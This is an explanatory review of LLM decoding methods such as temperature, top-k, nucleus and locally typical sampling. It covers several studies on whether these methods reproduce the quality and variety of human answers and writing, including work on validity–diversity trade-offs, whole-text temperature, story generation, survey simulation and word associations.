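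One decoder adjusted the temperature to reach a fixed entropy at every step. This flattened distributions that should have stayed sharp, and the decoder produced much worse text than the standard methods. Another added a little random noise to top-k, which changed the slope of the distribution, and it also did worse. A third deleted tokens at random but always kept the top-ranked one, and it did as well as the standard methods. When it could delete the top token too, its text became much worse.

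Two other new decoders, one of which picked a new random *k* at every step, kept all three properties and matched the standard methods. The exact truncation rule therefore seems to matter little for the trade-off between quality and diversity, at least for GPT-2. Random deletion shows that a decoder can depart from the ranking without harm. But it removes sensible and nonsensical tokens alike, so it does not solve the problem of C and D.

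#### Locally typical sampling

Locally typical sampling can discard the most probable tokens, as it does with A in the five-token example when τ = 0.3. The tokens it keeps are always consecutive in the probability ranking, so it cannot remove C while keeping both B and D. A token can therefore overtake a more probable one only if the method discards the more probable one as too predictable.

Locally typical sampling behaves like the other methods much of the time. Meister and colleagues note that when the model assigns reasonable probability to only a few tokens, locally typical and nucleus sampling keep the same ones. They tested nine settings of five sampling methods by generating stories with GPT-2 large. The stories' average human ratings ranged only from 4.09 to 4.15, compared with 4.12 for stories written by people.

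The settings differed more clearly on MAUVE, an automatic score from 0 to 1 that measures how closely a collection of generated texts resembles a collection of human ones. Locally typical sampling at τ = 0.2 had the highest human rating but the lowest MAUVE score, 0.78, while the other settings scored between 0.88 and 0.96. So decoders that readers rate about equally can still produce different distributions of text.

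### Sensible tokens far down the ranking

Banayeeanzade, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Sampling More, Getting Less*, studied how a model's ranking limits the variety of its acceptable outputs. Let *V* be the set of all acceptable, or valid, responses to a prompt. Validity is the probability that the generator produces one of them:

$$\text{Val}(Q) = \sum_{y \in V} Q(y)$$

Diversity looks only at the valid responses. It converts their entropy (in natural logarithms) into an equivalent number of equally likely responses, then divides by the number of valid responses that exist:

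$$\text{Div}(Q) = \frac{e^{H(Q \text{ restricted to } V)}}{|V|}$$

Suppose a prompt has four valid responses and the generator produces them with probabilities 0.7, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.1. Its entropy equals that of a uniform choice among about 2.56 responses, so its diversity is 2.56/4, or 0.64. If each response had probability 0.25, the diversity would be 1.

This definition assumes that people prefer all valid responses equally, which is rarely true. If 70 of 100 people gave the first response and ten gave each of the others, the generator with a diversity of 0.64 would match them exactly, while the one with a diversity of 1 would have a TVD of 0.45 from them. The study therefore measures how much of the acceptable range a generator covers, and a higher score may mean a worse match to human variability.

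Banayeeanzade and colleagues describe two ways a model can fall short. They count a token as valid if at least one valid response continues from it.

- **Order calibration** means that every valid token is at least as probable as every invalid one.
- **Shape calibration** means that each token's probability is proportional to the number of valid responses that continue from it.

Four of the 50 US states begin with "New". If the prompt asks for a random state and "New" is a single token, shape calibration requires "New" to have a probability of 4/50. "York" should follow it with a probability of 1/4, which gives New York 1/50, the same as every other state. Neither term refers to calibration to correctness or to human variability.

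#### The story test

To test order calibration, Banayeeanzade and colleagues took the start of a text, added one candidate token, and had the model finish the text by greedy decoding. A language model then scored the result from 1 to 10 for grammar, meaning and overall quality. They classified tokens as valid or invalid with a threshold of 9 on each score. These are some of the results for Qwen3.5-35B when a story began with "In":

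| Rank of next token | Start of the story | Score |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | "In 2045, the last library" | 10 |
| 43 | "Inedible, the clock on the wall" | 8 |
| 208 | "Ineeded to write a story" | 7 |
| 507 | "Inebriated by the scent of rain" | 10 |
| 10,002 | "In Eco-Station 42, the last human" | 10 |
| 23,606 | "In gone, the clock struck thirteen" | 7 |
| 35,007 | "In Darth Vader's castle" | 10 |

Top-k sampling could produce the story about Darth Vader only if *k* were at least 35,007, which would also allow "Ineeded" and "In gone".

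Banayeeanzade and colleagues calculated precision, the share of kept tokens that are valid, and recall, the share of valid continuations that remain reachable, for every cutoff. Precision fell sharply near the top of the ranking, while recall rose slowly even far down the ranking. They repeated the test with ten random prompts and up to three consecutive tokens. Even the best cutoff at each step lost some precision or some recall, and the trade-off got worse with each additional token.

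The labels are imperfect, since the judge agreed with human labels on about 81% of 100 texts. Labelling errors make valid and invalid tokens look mixed even where the model has ranked them correctly, but cases such as "Ineeded" show that some of the mixing is real. It is less clear how much human variability is lost because of this mixing. Very few people would start a story in Darth Vader's castle, so losing a token ranked that low matters much less than losing one that many people would choose.

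#### How losses add up over a text

A text is valid only if every token leaves a valid response possible, so the precision of a whole text is the product of the precision at each step. The same is true of recall. Taking logarithms turns these products into sums, so a decoder has a fixed total loss of precision to distribute across the text.

Banayeeanzade and colleagues call a step hard if keeping the log loss of precision at or below η costs at least ρ in log recall. Suppose a text has *m* hard steps and the decoder must produce valid texts with a probability of at least 1 − δ. Their first theorem then limits the share of valid texts that it can reach:

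$$\text{Recall} \le \exp\!\left[-\rho\left(m - \frac{-\ln(1-\delta)}{\eta}\right)\right]$$

The bound applies when the term in round brackets is positive. If 90% of texts must be valid, the losses across all steps can total at most −ln 0.9, or about 0.105. With η = 0.01, the loss can exceed η on at most ten hard steps. If there are 30 hard steps, the decoder must give up recall on the other 20. Losing a fifth of the valid continuations at each of those 20 steps leaves 0.8^20, or about 1%, of the valid texts.

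The theorem assumes that decoders choose among the tokens they keep with equal probability. It does not establish how many hard steps a real text contains, and the experiments covered only three consecutive tokens. The theorem also gives equal weight to every valid text, so a decoder that could not produce 99% of them might still be able to produce most of what people write.

### Too much probability on a few tokens

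A model can rank every valid token first and still produce little variety if it gives nearly all the probability to one or two of them. The second theorem covers this case. It assumes a perfect ranking, a constant ratio between each token's probability and the next one's, and a number of valid tokens at each position that does not depend on the earlier choices. If validity is at least 1 − ε and *m* positions have two or more valid tokens, then at any temperature

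$$\text{Div} \le e^{-m\,c(\varepsilon)}$$

where *c*(ε) is positive and approaches ln 2 as ε approaches 0. Near-perfect validity therefore costs at least about half of the diversity at each position where the text can branch.

For example, suppose only the two most probable tokens are valid at every step, and each token is a tenth as probable as the one ranked above it. The valid tokens have probabilities of 0.90 and 0.09, which leaves 0.01 for the invalid ones. Over ten steps, validity is 0.90 and diversity is 0.02. At temperature 2, the valid tokens have probabilities of 0.68 and 0.22, so diversity rises to 0.24 but validity falls to 0.35.

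Real distributions are less regular. Banayeeanzade and colleagues found that the probabilities typically drop quickly over the first few tokens and then level off into a long tail. A higher temperature moves some probability to less likely valid tokens, but also to thousands of invalid tokens in the tail.

#### Random digits and US states

Validity and diversity can be calculated exactly in two simple tasks. In the first, Olmo-3-7B-Instruct had to generate two, three or four random digits. For three digits there are 1,000 valid responses, and a few were orders of magnitude more probable than the rest. Raising the temperature made the rare valid responses more probable, but it increased the probability of invalid responses even more. The trade-off between validity and diversity became steeper as the number of digits grew, as the theorem predicts, and steeper still when the prompt restricted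 the sum of the digits.

In the second task, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct had to name a random US state. Besides the standard methods, Banayeeanzade and colleagues tested a cutoff that was given the number of valid tokens at each step and kept that many of the most likely tokens, without using information about which ones were valid. This cutoff achieved perfect validity and diversity, so Llama must have ranked the valid tokens above the invalid ones. The standard methods fell short because their thresholds kept the wrong number of tokens.

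This result limits how much the shared ranking can explain. When the model correctly ranks a short list of answers, the choice of *n* makes a large difference. With random digits, the same cutoff often scored nearly perfectly, but it scored lower when the prompt restricted the sum, because some valid tokens then ranked below invalid ones.

Equal probabilities are a reasonable target for random digits, but they are a doubtful model of how people name states, because people would probably name some far more often than others.

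### Comparing decoders at the same validity

Banayeeanzade and colleagues also compared decoders on open-ended prompts. They tried temperatures from 0.01 to 3 with several truncation settings and drew 1,000 responses for each combination. For each method, they reported the highest diversity it reached while keeping validity at 0.8 or above. They compared these methods with an "oracle" filter, which restricted the first two tokens to those the judge had marked as valid and then let the model continue normally.

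Embedding diversity is the average semantic distance between pairs of responses. Self-BLEU measures how many word sequences the responses share, so a lower score means more variety.

| Method | Embedding diversity | Self-BLEU |
|---|---|---|
| Oracle filter | 0.40 ± 0.15 | 0.69 ± 0.21 |
| Top-k | 0.33 ± 0.14 | 0.71 ± 0.17 |
| Min-p | 0.29 ± 0.13 | 0.80 ± 0.16 |
| Nucleus (top-p) | 0.25 ± 0.12 | 0.86 ± 0.13 |
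| No truncation | 0.25 ± 0.11 | 0.86 ± 0.12 |

On these averages, top-k produced about a third more embedding diversity than nucleus sampling, which did no better than temperature alone. The averages alone don't settle whether the methods differ, because the gap of 0.08 is smaller than the spread of either method and the paper does not specify what the spreads measure. If they come mostly from differences between prompts, top-k could still have produced more diversity on nearly every prompt.

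High temperatures may explain top-k's lead. If the decoder applies temperature first, the distribution at temperature 3 can be so flat that a nucleus threshold of 0.95 keeps thousands of tokens, whereas top-k never keeps more than *k*. Nucleus sampling would then need a lower temperature to keep 80% of its outputs valid. Giulianelli and colleagues did not test temperatures above 1, so such a difference would not contradict their results.

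The oracle's better results suggest that tokens outside the usual cutoffs can add variety, even when the filter affects only the first two tokens. The oracle also seems to have sampled the valid tokens with equal probability, so part of the gain may come from flattening the distribution rather than from including lower-ranked tokens.

### Temperature on tokens and temperature on whole texts

Common decoders share another feature, which is that they rescale the probabilities separately at each token. People often assume that a temperature of 0.5 sharpens the distribution over whole texts in the way it sharpens the distribution over tokens. Karan and Du (2025), in *Reasoning with Sampling*, call this a common misconception. Applying temperature to whole texts would mean

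$$Q_T(x) = \frac{P(x)^{1/T}}{\sum_y P(y)^{1/T}}$$

where the sum covers every possible text.

Suppose a text starts with either A or B. A has probability 0.6 and is followed by one of ten equally likely endings. B has probability 0.4 and only one possible ending. Each text that starts with A therefore has probability 0.06, and the only text that starts with B has probability 0.4.

Suppose a model starts a text with A with probability 0.6 and with B with probability 0.4, and that A has ten equally likely endings while B has only one. At temperature 0.5, a standard decoder squares 0.6 and 0.4 to get 0.36 and 0.16, then rescales them, which raises A's probability to 69%. The ten endings stay equally likely. If the temperature applies to whole texts instead, each A text has a weight of 0.06², or 0.0036, for a total of 0.036. The B text has a weight of 0.16, which is 82% of the combined weight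 of all eleven texts.

| | Ancestral sampling | Temperature 0.5 per token | Temperature 0.5 on whole texts |
|---|---|---|---|
| All texts starting with A | 0.60 | 0.69 | 0.18 |
| Each text starting with A | 0.06 | 0.07 | 0.02 |
| The text starting with B | 0.40 | 0.31 | 0.82 |

In this example, lowering the per-token temperature makes the most probable text less likely and the texts more varied. The entropy of the first token falls from 0.97 to 0.89 bits, but the entropy of the whole text rises from 2.96 to 3.19 bits because the decoder chooses the branch with ten endings more often. Lowering entropy at every step therefore does not necessarily lower it for whole texts. A similar effect could have contributed to the odd results at temperature 0.5 in the study by Giulianelli and colleagues, but it would not explain why those translations also moved so far from the human ones.

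#### Why the two differ

*Depth-Entropy Guided Sampling for Training-Free LLM Reasoning* (2026) gives a short proof. Per-token temperature divides by a new total at every step:

$$Q(x) = \frac{P(x)^{1/T}}{Z_1 Z_2 \cdots Z_n}, \qquad Z_i = \sum_v p(v \mid x_1,\dots,x_{i-1})^{1/T}$$

The two methods agree only if the product of these totals is the same for every text. In the example, the total at the second step is 10 × 0.1² = 0.1 after A and 1 after B. Dividing by 0.1 multiplies the weight of every A text by ten.

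*Scalable Power Sampling* (2026) proves that sharpening whole texts is equivalent to sharpening each token's probability and multiplying it by a factor that depends on how probable the token's continuations are. In the example above, the factor is 0.1 for A and 1 for B, so A's weight falls from 0.36 to 0.036 and B's stays at 0.16. A standard decoder leaves this factor out because it depends on everything that might follow and cannot be calculated from the next-token probabilities.

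Applying temperature to each token separately can distort a model's uncertainty for reasons unrelated to meaning. *Long Horizon Temperature Scaling* (Shih, Sadigh and Ermon, 2023) describes a model that chooses between three actions, "tap cabinet", "tap door" and "close door". Each has a probability of 0.3, with 0.1 left for irrelevant answers. Two of the actions begin with "tap", so that token has a probability of 0.6. At a per-token temperature of 0.5, each "tap" action rises to 0.39 and "close door" falls to 0.20. Applying the same temperature to whole texts would keep the three actions equal, at about 0.32 each if the irrelevant answers count as one text. The lower per-token temperature therefore creates a preference for the "tap" actions that the model didn't have, and that people wouldn't have either if they chose the three actions equally often.

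#### Truncation and the order of whole texts

Truncation has the same effect. With *k* = 2, top-k sampling keeps both A and B but only two of A's ten endings, and rescaling gives each of those endings a probability of 0.5. The probability of each remaining A text rises from 0.06 to 0.30, while that of the B text stays at 0.40. Rescaling once over all three remaining texts would keep their original proportions, giving 0.12 for each A text and 0.77 for the B text.

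Common decoders preserve the ranking of tokens, but rescaling at each step can reverse the ranking of whole texts. If A had a probability of 0.8 and B 0.2, each A text would have a probability of 0.08 and the B text 0.20. Top-k with *k* = 2 would raise each remaining A text to 0.40 and leave the B text at 0.20.

*Local and Global Decoding in Text Generation* (Gareev, Hofmann and colleagues, 2024) calls the two approaches local and global decoding. It proves that the Kullback–Leibler divergence between them can grow in proportion to the maximum length of the text. For nucleus sampling, the divergence is at most log<sub>2</sub>(1/*p*) bits per token, or 0.15 bits at a threshold of 0.9. The bound for top-k is much weaker, at about 10 bits per token with *k* = 50 and the vocabulary of about 50,000 tokens used in the experiments, although the typical divergence may be far smaller.

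### What happened when researchers changed whole texts

Global decoding respects the model's probabilities more faithfully, so it might seem likely to produce more natural text. Gareev and colleagues found the opposite with four Pythia models of 70 million to 2.8 billion parameters. They generated texts of up to 512 tokens without a prompt and used MAUVE to compare them with human text from the web. The table gives the scores for the largest model:

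| Setting | Local | Global |
|---|---|---|
| No truncation | 0.59 | 0.53 |
| Nucleus, *p* = 0.95 | 0.49 | 0.17 |
| Nucleus, *p* = 0.9 | 0.51 | 0.11 |
| Top-k, *k* = 100 | 0.38 | 0.06 |

Without truncation the two methods are identical, so the difference in the first row is sampling noise. In the other rows, global decoding did far worse, and its texts were shorter and more repetitive.

Gareev and colleagues attribute this to local rescaling, which affects varied and repetitive text differently. Where many continuations are possible, truncation discards a lot of probability, and rescaling greatly raises the probabilities of the remaining tokens. In a repetitive loop, one token already has nearly all the probability, so truncation discards almost nothing and rescaling changes little. Local decoding therefore favours varied texts over loops, and longer texts over shorter ones. Temperature, top-k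 and nucleus sampling all rescale locally, so they all have this effect.

The global texts were approximate samples, because nobody can add up the probabilities of all possible texts. The researchers repeatedly drew a new local sample and used its probability to decide whether to replace the current one. The scores levelled off after about 100 rounds and the researchers ran 500, so the approximation probably does not explain the result. MAUVE compares whole collections of texts, so the study does not show how much responses to a single prompt varied.

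Shih and colleagues approximated whole-text temperature by fine-tuning GPT-2, giving more weight to passages whose next few tokens were jointly probable. For the medium and large models, this balanced high probability and low repetition better than per-token temperature did. But the texts did not become more like human writing, as measured by MAUVE. GPT-2 large scored 0.76 without any change in temperature, 0.57 with a per-token temperature of 0.8, and 0.41 with a whole-text temperature of 0.9.

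Whole-text sharpening has been more useful for problems with a correct answer. Karan and Du start with a sampled solution, pick a random point in it, and let the model rewrite everything after that point. They accept or reject the new version according to its probability, then repeat. With a whole-text temperature of 0.25, Qwen2.5-Math-7B solved 74.8% of a set of competition mathematics problems, compared with 69.0% for ordinary low-temperature sampling and 49.6% for ancestral sampling. The method generated about nine times as many tokens as ordinary sampling.

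When Karan and Du allowed many attempts per problem, their method solved about as many problems as ancestral sampling, and they take this as evidence that it preserved diversity. But the test counts only correct answers, so it would not detect a loss of variety in wording or approach. *A Critical Look at Power Sampling when Test Time Sharpening LLMs* (2026) found that this method and later, faster ones do not sample accurately from the sharpened distribution with a realistic amount of computing. The gains in accuracy therefore do not show how varied texts would be under a true whole-text temperature.

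## Does the finding hold for instruction-tuned and current models?

The finding holds only partly. In the closest follow-up to the study by Giulianelli and colleagues, mild truncation settings again gave fairly similar results, but temperature made a larger difference, and the better direction to change it depended on the model. Tests of newer models suggest a more basic problem, which is that many of them give nearly the same answer every time. Raising the temperature often fails to produce the range of answers people would give.

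### A larger test with stories

*The Geometry of Creative Variability* (Garces Arias, Rodemann and Heumann, 2025) takes 500 story prompts, each with exactly ten human stories, from the Reddit forum that Giulianelli and colleagues also used. Four models each wrote ten stories per prompt under each of five decoder settings, 100,000 in total. GPT2-XL and Gemma-2B are base models, trained only to continue text. Mistral-7B-Instruct and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct were further trained to follow users' requests (instruction tuning).

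#### What the score of 0.434 measures

For each prompt, the researchers averaged the distances between pairs of stories in meaning, vocabulary and syntax. These three averages locate the prompt as a point in three-dimensional space, so people have a cloud of 500 points, and so does each combination of model and setting. The convex hull of a cloud is the smallest shape without dents that contains all its points. Garces Arias and colleagues compare the corners of the human hull with those of the model's:

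$$\text{Overlap} = \tfrac{1}{2}\left(\text{share of model corners near a human corner} + \text{share of human corners near a model corner}\right)$$

The overlap score is 1 if every corner has a close counterpart on the other hull and 0 if none does. If each hull had 30 corners and only one pair was close, the score would be 0.033.

The best result was 0.434, for Gemma at a temperature of 0.7. The paper's method section defines calibration as the overlap alone, but its results list overlap separately, with a maximum of only 0.033. The 0.434 is an "overall calibration" score. The paper lists the components for the ten best combinations, and all ten scores fit the following sum to three decimals:

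$$0.4 \times \text{overlap} + \frac{0.3}{1 + \text{distance between centres}} + 0.3 \times \frac{\text{smaller volume}}{\text{larger volume}}$$

For Gemma at 0.7, the three terms are 0.013, 0.143 and 0.277, so nearly two thirds of the best score comes from the hulls having similar volumes.

A hull's volume depends on how much variety differs between prompts. A model that wrote ten near-copies for some prompts and ten very different stories for others could therefore have a large hull. The hull also doesn't record which point belongs to which prompt, so a model could vary most where people varied least and still score well. A score of 0.434 does not mean that Gemma reproduced 43% of human variability, and it doesn't show whether its stories varied too much or too little.

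The vocabulary figures are also questionable. The average distance between human stories was 0.328, which would mean that two stories shared about two thirds of their combined vocabulary. That much overlap is hard to believe for stories by different people that averaged about 300 tokens.

#### Temperature had opposite effects in the two kinds of model

These are the overall scores for all 20 combinations:

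| Model | Temperature 0.7 | Temperature 1.2 | Top-k 40 | Nucleus 0.9 | Locally typical 0.95 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT2-XL (base) | 0.333 | 0.188 | 0.300 | 0.240 | 0.231 |
| Gemma-2B (base) | 0.434 | 0.212 | 0.386 | 0.286 | 0.279 |
| Mistral-7B-Instruct | 0.309 | 0.399 | 0.403 | 0.391 | 0.354 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 0.196 | 0.409 | 0.199 | 0.175 | 0.215 |

Garces Arias and colleagues found no significant difference between the four families of decoder (p = 0.895), but this only weakly supports the 2023 finding. Their test put temperatures 0.7 and 1.2 in one family, although both base models scored better at 0.7 and both instruction-tuned models scored better at 1.2. These opposite effects almost cancel out when averaged over the four models (0.32 at 0.7 and 0.30 at 1.2). The test also had only four scores for each of the other families, too few to detect anything but a large difference.

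In every model, the results differ more between the two temperatures than among the three truncation methods. For Llama, the gap is 0.21 between the temperatures and 0.04 among the truncation methods. This fits the narrower version of the 2023 finding, that mild truncation settings have similar effects.

The effects are probably opposite because base models vary too much at a high temperature, while instruction-tuned models vary too little at a low one. The score can't confirm this because it doesn't distinguish too much variation from too little. The comparison also can't isolate the effect of instruction tuning, since the tuned models come from different families and are several times larger than the base models.

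#### Why 39% to 72% of the variance lies between settings

A second result seems to contradict the test of decoder families. Garces Arias and colleagues report that between 39% and 72% of the variance in diversity comes from the choice of decoder setting. For each model they calculate

$$\text{share between settings} = \frac{B}{B + W}$$

where *B* is the variance of the five settings' average diversity, and *W* is the variance between prompts under one setting, averaged over the settings. For Gemma, *B* is 0.233 and *W* is 0.091, which gives 72%. GPT2-XL has 65%, Llama 50% and Mistral 39%.

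This calculation doesn't use the human stories. It shows that the settings changed how varied the stories were, while the test of families measured whether some decoders came closer to the human level. Two settings can differ greatly in variety and still be equally far from that level if one is above it and the other below.

The share also depends on which settings the researchers chose. Temperatures of 0.7 and 1.2 are far apart, and comparing only nucleus thresholds of 0.9 and 0.95 would probably give a much smaller share. *B* measures the effect of a user's choice of setting, although Garces Arias and colleagues call it epistemic uncertainty. Even a model with perfect knowledge of human writing would show this effect.

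#### The comparison with the 2023 study

The 2023 study described GPT-2's stories as moderately too varied, though its figures show a clear excess only in syntax. Garces Arias and colleagues write that it found too little diversity in the stories, but the follow-up does not extend any such finding.

It also left out ancestral sampling, so it cannot test the claim that unmodified probabilities match people best. GPT2-XL scored best at a temperature of 0.7, whereas GPT-2 large did worst at 0.5 in the 2023 study. The two results may not conflict, because the temperatures and measures differ and 0.7 is less likely than 0.5 to produce repetitive loops.

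### How much newer models vary at a temperature of 1

In *COGGYM*, Wu, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested 50 models released between April 2024 and April 2026. They converted 258 published psychology experiments into a common format, so that models and people would see closely matched instructions, questions and response options. The experiments cover everyday reasoning about matters such as blame, other people's beliefs and physical events. Each model answered every question ten times.

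The researchers also compared the spread of repeated answers with the spread of participants' answers to the same questions. At a temperature of 1, the models' variability as a share of human variability was:

| Model | Share of human variability |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 72% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 38% |
| Gemma 4 | 14% |
| Claude Opus | 10% |

The models differ from each other much more than mild decoder settings did in the study by Giulianelli and colleagues. These differences between models are in their own distributions, since a temperature of 1 leaves the probabilities unchanged.

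A model can predict people's average answers fairly well and still miss their spread. On text questions, Gemini 3.1 Pro's average answers explained 59% of the variation in people's average answers, the best result of any model. But when Wu and colleagues treated its ten runs as a distribution, the typical distance from the human distribution was 0.29 on a scale from 0 to 1. Two halves of the human sample were only 0.05 apart on average.

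In one question, a man says that his new laptop cost $51, and participants estimate how likely various prices are. People treated the number as a loose report and spread their estimates over six prices from $50 to $1,001, with only about 19% on $51. Gemini put 100% on $51 in every run, and GPT-5.2 averaged about 80%. Claude Opus 4.7 put 90% to 95% on $51 in five runs and gave every price the same probability in the other five. Neither kind of answer resembled the human pattern. Wu and colleagues chose this question as an example of severe disagreement, so it is not typical.

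Their measurements used only one temperature, so they cannot show whether a higher one would close the gap.

### Does raising the temperature restore human variety?

#### Word associations

Rodriguez and colleagues ran their word-association test at temperatures up to 2 and collected 100 answers from each model for each of 490 cues. About 100 people per cue gave an average of 38.4 different answers.

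They also scored how typical the answers were. An answer's typicality is the number of standard deviations by which its share of human answers exceeds the average share for that cue. The human average is 1.67, with each answer weighted by how often people gave it.

| Temperature | Mistral 7B: answers | Typicality | Llama 8B: answers | Typicality | Qwen 32B: answers | Typicality |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
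| 0.3 | 2.9 | 1.62 | 1.5 | 2.07 | 1.1 | 2.60 |
| 1 | 14.5 | 1.50 | 6.8 | 1.81 | 1.4 | 2.56 |
| 1.5 | 24.6 | 0.97 | 16.5 | 1.41 | 1.8 | 2.52 |
| 2 | 33.8 | 0.63 | 27.5 | 1.00 | 2.6 | 2.47 |

No setting matched people on both measures. Llama matched people's typicality at a temperature somewhere between 1 and 1.5, but there it gave fewer than half as many different answers as people did. At a temperature of 2, Mistral gave nearly as many different answers per cue as people did, but many were words that few people had chosen. Over all the cues together, it used 9,749 different words, compared with 9,175 for people.

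Qwen hardly responded to temperature at all. Rodriguez and colleagues compare it to a single typical person who always gives the most common association.

#### Why a high temperature can add noise before it adds variety

Temperature changes the ratio between two probabilities by raising it to the power 1/*T*. Suppose that after the cue "beach", a model gives "sand" a million times the probability of "sun". At a temperature of 2, "sand" is still a thousand times as probable. The ratio would fall to two to one only at a temperature of about 20.

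Meanwhile, the irrelevant words become more likely too. Suppose the vocabulary also contains 50,000 irrelevant tokens, each a billion times less probable than "sand". At a temperature of 1 they hold 0.005% of the probability between them. At a temperature of 2, each is only about 32,000 times less probable than "sand", and together they outweigh it:

| | Temperature 1 | Temperature 2 |
|---|---|---|
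| "sand" | 99.995% | 38.7% |
| "sun" | 0.0001% | 0.04% |
| All irrelevant tokens | 0.005% | 61.2% |

Here the higher temperature produces a lot of variety, but almost none of it matches the variety in people's answers. Real distributions differ in how improbable the irrelevant tokens are. Qwen's answers stayed typical even at a temperature of 2, so its irrelevant tokens must have been extremely improbable.

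Truncation could remove the noise. If the decoder kept only "sand" and "sun", their probabilities at a temperature of 20 would be about 67% and 33%. This would work only if the model ranked the words people use above the others and someone knew how many to keep. Rodriguez and colleagues varied only the temperature, so their results don't show how well truncation would work with a high temperature.

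#### Judgements about "even" and "only"

In *Focus particles and scalar inferences across humans and language models*, Brousse and Radpour (2026) studied how the words "even" and "only" affect judgements of ability. "Even Mike can bake a cake" suggests that Mike is a poor cook, while "only Mike can bake a cake" suggests that he is a good one. They showed 60 such sentences to 108 people, who rated the ability of the person described in each sentence from 1 to 5. Llama 3.3 70B rated every sentence 20 times at a temperature of 1, under each of four layouts of the scale.

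People's ratings averaged 2.07 for "even" and 4.31 for "only". Llama's averaged 1.41 and 5.00, a larger difference in the same direction. All 2,400 of Llama's ratings for "only" were 5.

Brousse and Radpour then tried temperatures from 0 to 2 on some of the sentences, again with 20 ratings each time, and the ratings remained highly stable. Brousse and Radpour conclude that temperature can add randomness only to the distribution the model already has, so it changes little when nearly all the probability is on one answer. The test covers one model and a task with five possible answers, but its result resembles Qwen's on word associations.

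#### Simulated survey answers

*The Limits of Simulated Societies* (Ziaei, 2026) used the World Values Survey, which asks people in many countries about their beliefs and values. Each model read a roughly 60-word description of a real respondent and predicted that person's answer to a question. The test covered 10,000 respondent-question pairs from 12 countries. Ziaei divided the standard deviation of the predictions by that of the human answers, so a ratio of 1 means the predictions varied as much as the human answers.

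The temperature experiment used two models with extra training on survey answers:

| Ratio of predicted to human spread | *T* = 0 | *T* = 0.5 | *T* = 0.7 | *T* = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tulu 3 70B | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.51 |
| Qwen 3.5 9B | 0.62 | 0.62 | 0.63 | 0.65 |

At a temperature of 0, the decoder adds no randomness, so all the spread comes from differences between the descriptions. Raising the temperature to 1 changed only 3.7% of Tulu's answers and 7.1% of Qwen's. Rerunning Qwen at 0 changed 1.3% of its answers, because greedy decoding does not always give identical results in practice. At the higher temperature, the Wasserstein distance from the human answers stayed almost the same for both models.

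The experiment included a temperature of 1, which is ancestral sampling, so a low temperature did not cause the missing spread. It did not test temperatures above 1, and Ziaei limits the claim to the tested range. But a single higher temperature is unlikely to match the human spread in both Britain and Nigeria, because Tulu produced 87% of that spread for Britain and only 11% for Nigeria.

#### Evidence that a higher temperature helps

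In *Beyond Marginal Distributions*, Williams, Weeber and colleagues (2026) found clearer benefits with the same survey. They instructed Phi-3, a small Microsoft model, to answer as a member of a particular group, such as Germans or women. They also tested OpinionGPT, a set of versions of a model trained on Reddit posts by members of such groups. They drew 500 answers per question and measured the distance from the human answers on a scale from 0 to 1.

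| Temperature | OpinionGPT: distance | Variance | Phi-3: distance | Variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 0.223 | 0.104 | 0.235 | 0.068 |
| 0.8 | 0.205 | 0.108 | 0.224 | 0.073 |
| 1.0 | 0.192 | 0.112 | 0.213 | 0.078 |

Raising the temperature from 0.6 to 1 cut the distance by 14% for OpinionGPT and 9% for Phi-3. It also reduced the number of questions that received the same answer in every run. Phi-3's answers still varied less than people's at every temperature.

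The drawback was that far more answers were invalid, meaning they did not match any of the options. Williams and colleagues chose 0.9 for their main experiments as a compromise. Even at that setting, 5% to 6% of Phi-3's answers and 6% to 14% of OpinionGPT's were invalid, depending on the group. By comparison, fewer than 3% of people in each group gave no valid answer.

The two survey studies' results differ partly because the studies produced variety in different ways. Williams and colleagues gave a model the same description of a group 500 times, so all the variation came from random draws. Ziaei gave a different description for each respondent. The models also differ in how concentrated their probabilities are, and temperature has more effect when several answers are reasonably likely. Neither study used a temperature above 1, so the gains that Williams and colleagues found come from sharpening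 the model's distribution less, and they do not show that raising the temperature above 1 to flatten it would help.

#### Conversations between models

*Multi-LLM Systems Exhibit Robust Semantic Collapse* (Kong, Lai and colleagues, 2026) measured variety in long conversations between copies of a model. In the basic set-up, three copies talked for up to 1,000 rounds without a set topic. The researchers compared the embeddings of successive ten-round blocks with that of the opening block, and also compared separately started conversations with each other.

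The conversations kept adding new words but stayed close in meaning to where they had begun, a pattern that Kong and colleagues call semantic collapse. Raising the temperature from 0 to 2 widened this gap between words and meaning:

| Change from temperature 0 to 2 | Phi-4 | GPT-4-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Number of different words | 36 times as many | 21 times as many |
| Distance in meaning from the opening | 0.15 to 0.02 | 0.11 to 0.03 |
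| Distance in meaning between conversations | 0.45 to 0.02 | 0.27 to 0.04 |

Measured by vocabulary alone, the conversations would appear far more varied at the higher temperature. The embedding distances between them may be low because text at a temperature of 2 breaks down into random words, and an embedding model places all such text in roughly the same region. The low distances would then reflect a loss of meaning rather than convergence on one idea.

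These figures show why researchers need to measure meaning as well as wording when they raise the temperature. They do not show what a moderate increase would do, because the effect was not a steady decline as the temperature rose from 0 to 2. Conversations in which models read each other's output also differ from separate answers to one prompt.

### Why repeated runs are not a sample of different people

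Studies like these often compare repeated runs of one model with answers from different people. Brousse and Radpour object that the runs vary around a single fixed judgement, whereas people vary because they interpret things differently. Repeated runs with the same prompt do not come from separate people, so researchers cannot split the variation among runs into differences between people and variation within each person.

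Despite the objection, a model's answers to a single question could in principle match people's answers in frequency, because models learn from text by many authors. Each run would then resemble an answer from a newly chosen person. Repeated sampling does not itself prevent this, but the models in these studies mostly do not behave this way.

A model can match a population's answers to each question without matching how those answers go together. Suppose half of the population supports two policies and the other half opposes both. A model that answers each question in a separate run, with a 50% chance of supporting the policy, matches the population on each question. But if researchers pair up its answers to make simulated people, half of those people will support one policy and oppose the other, which nobody in the population does. Changing the temperature cannot fix this, because the decoder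 treats each run independently.

Williams and colleagues tested for such patterns by measuring which survey answers rise and fall together across ten demographic groups. OpinionGPT came closer to people's answers on individual questions, but Phi-3 with group instructions came slightly closer to the correlations between answers. Neither model reproduced the human correlations. The test used group averages, so it does not show whether the models could simulate consistent individuals.

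Variation between runs can also come from errors. In one experiment from the collection by Wu and colleagues, participants see a picture of pirates who walk past a map without picking it up and go straight to where they dig. People infer that the pirates already knew where the treasure was, and rate their knowledge at 82 out of 100 on average. Some runs of Gemini 3.1 Pro described the scene correctly and answered 80 to 85, while others answered 20 to 30. The higher spread here reflects an unreliable reading of the picture, and treating it as a range of human opinion would be misleading.

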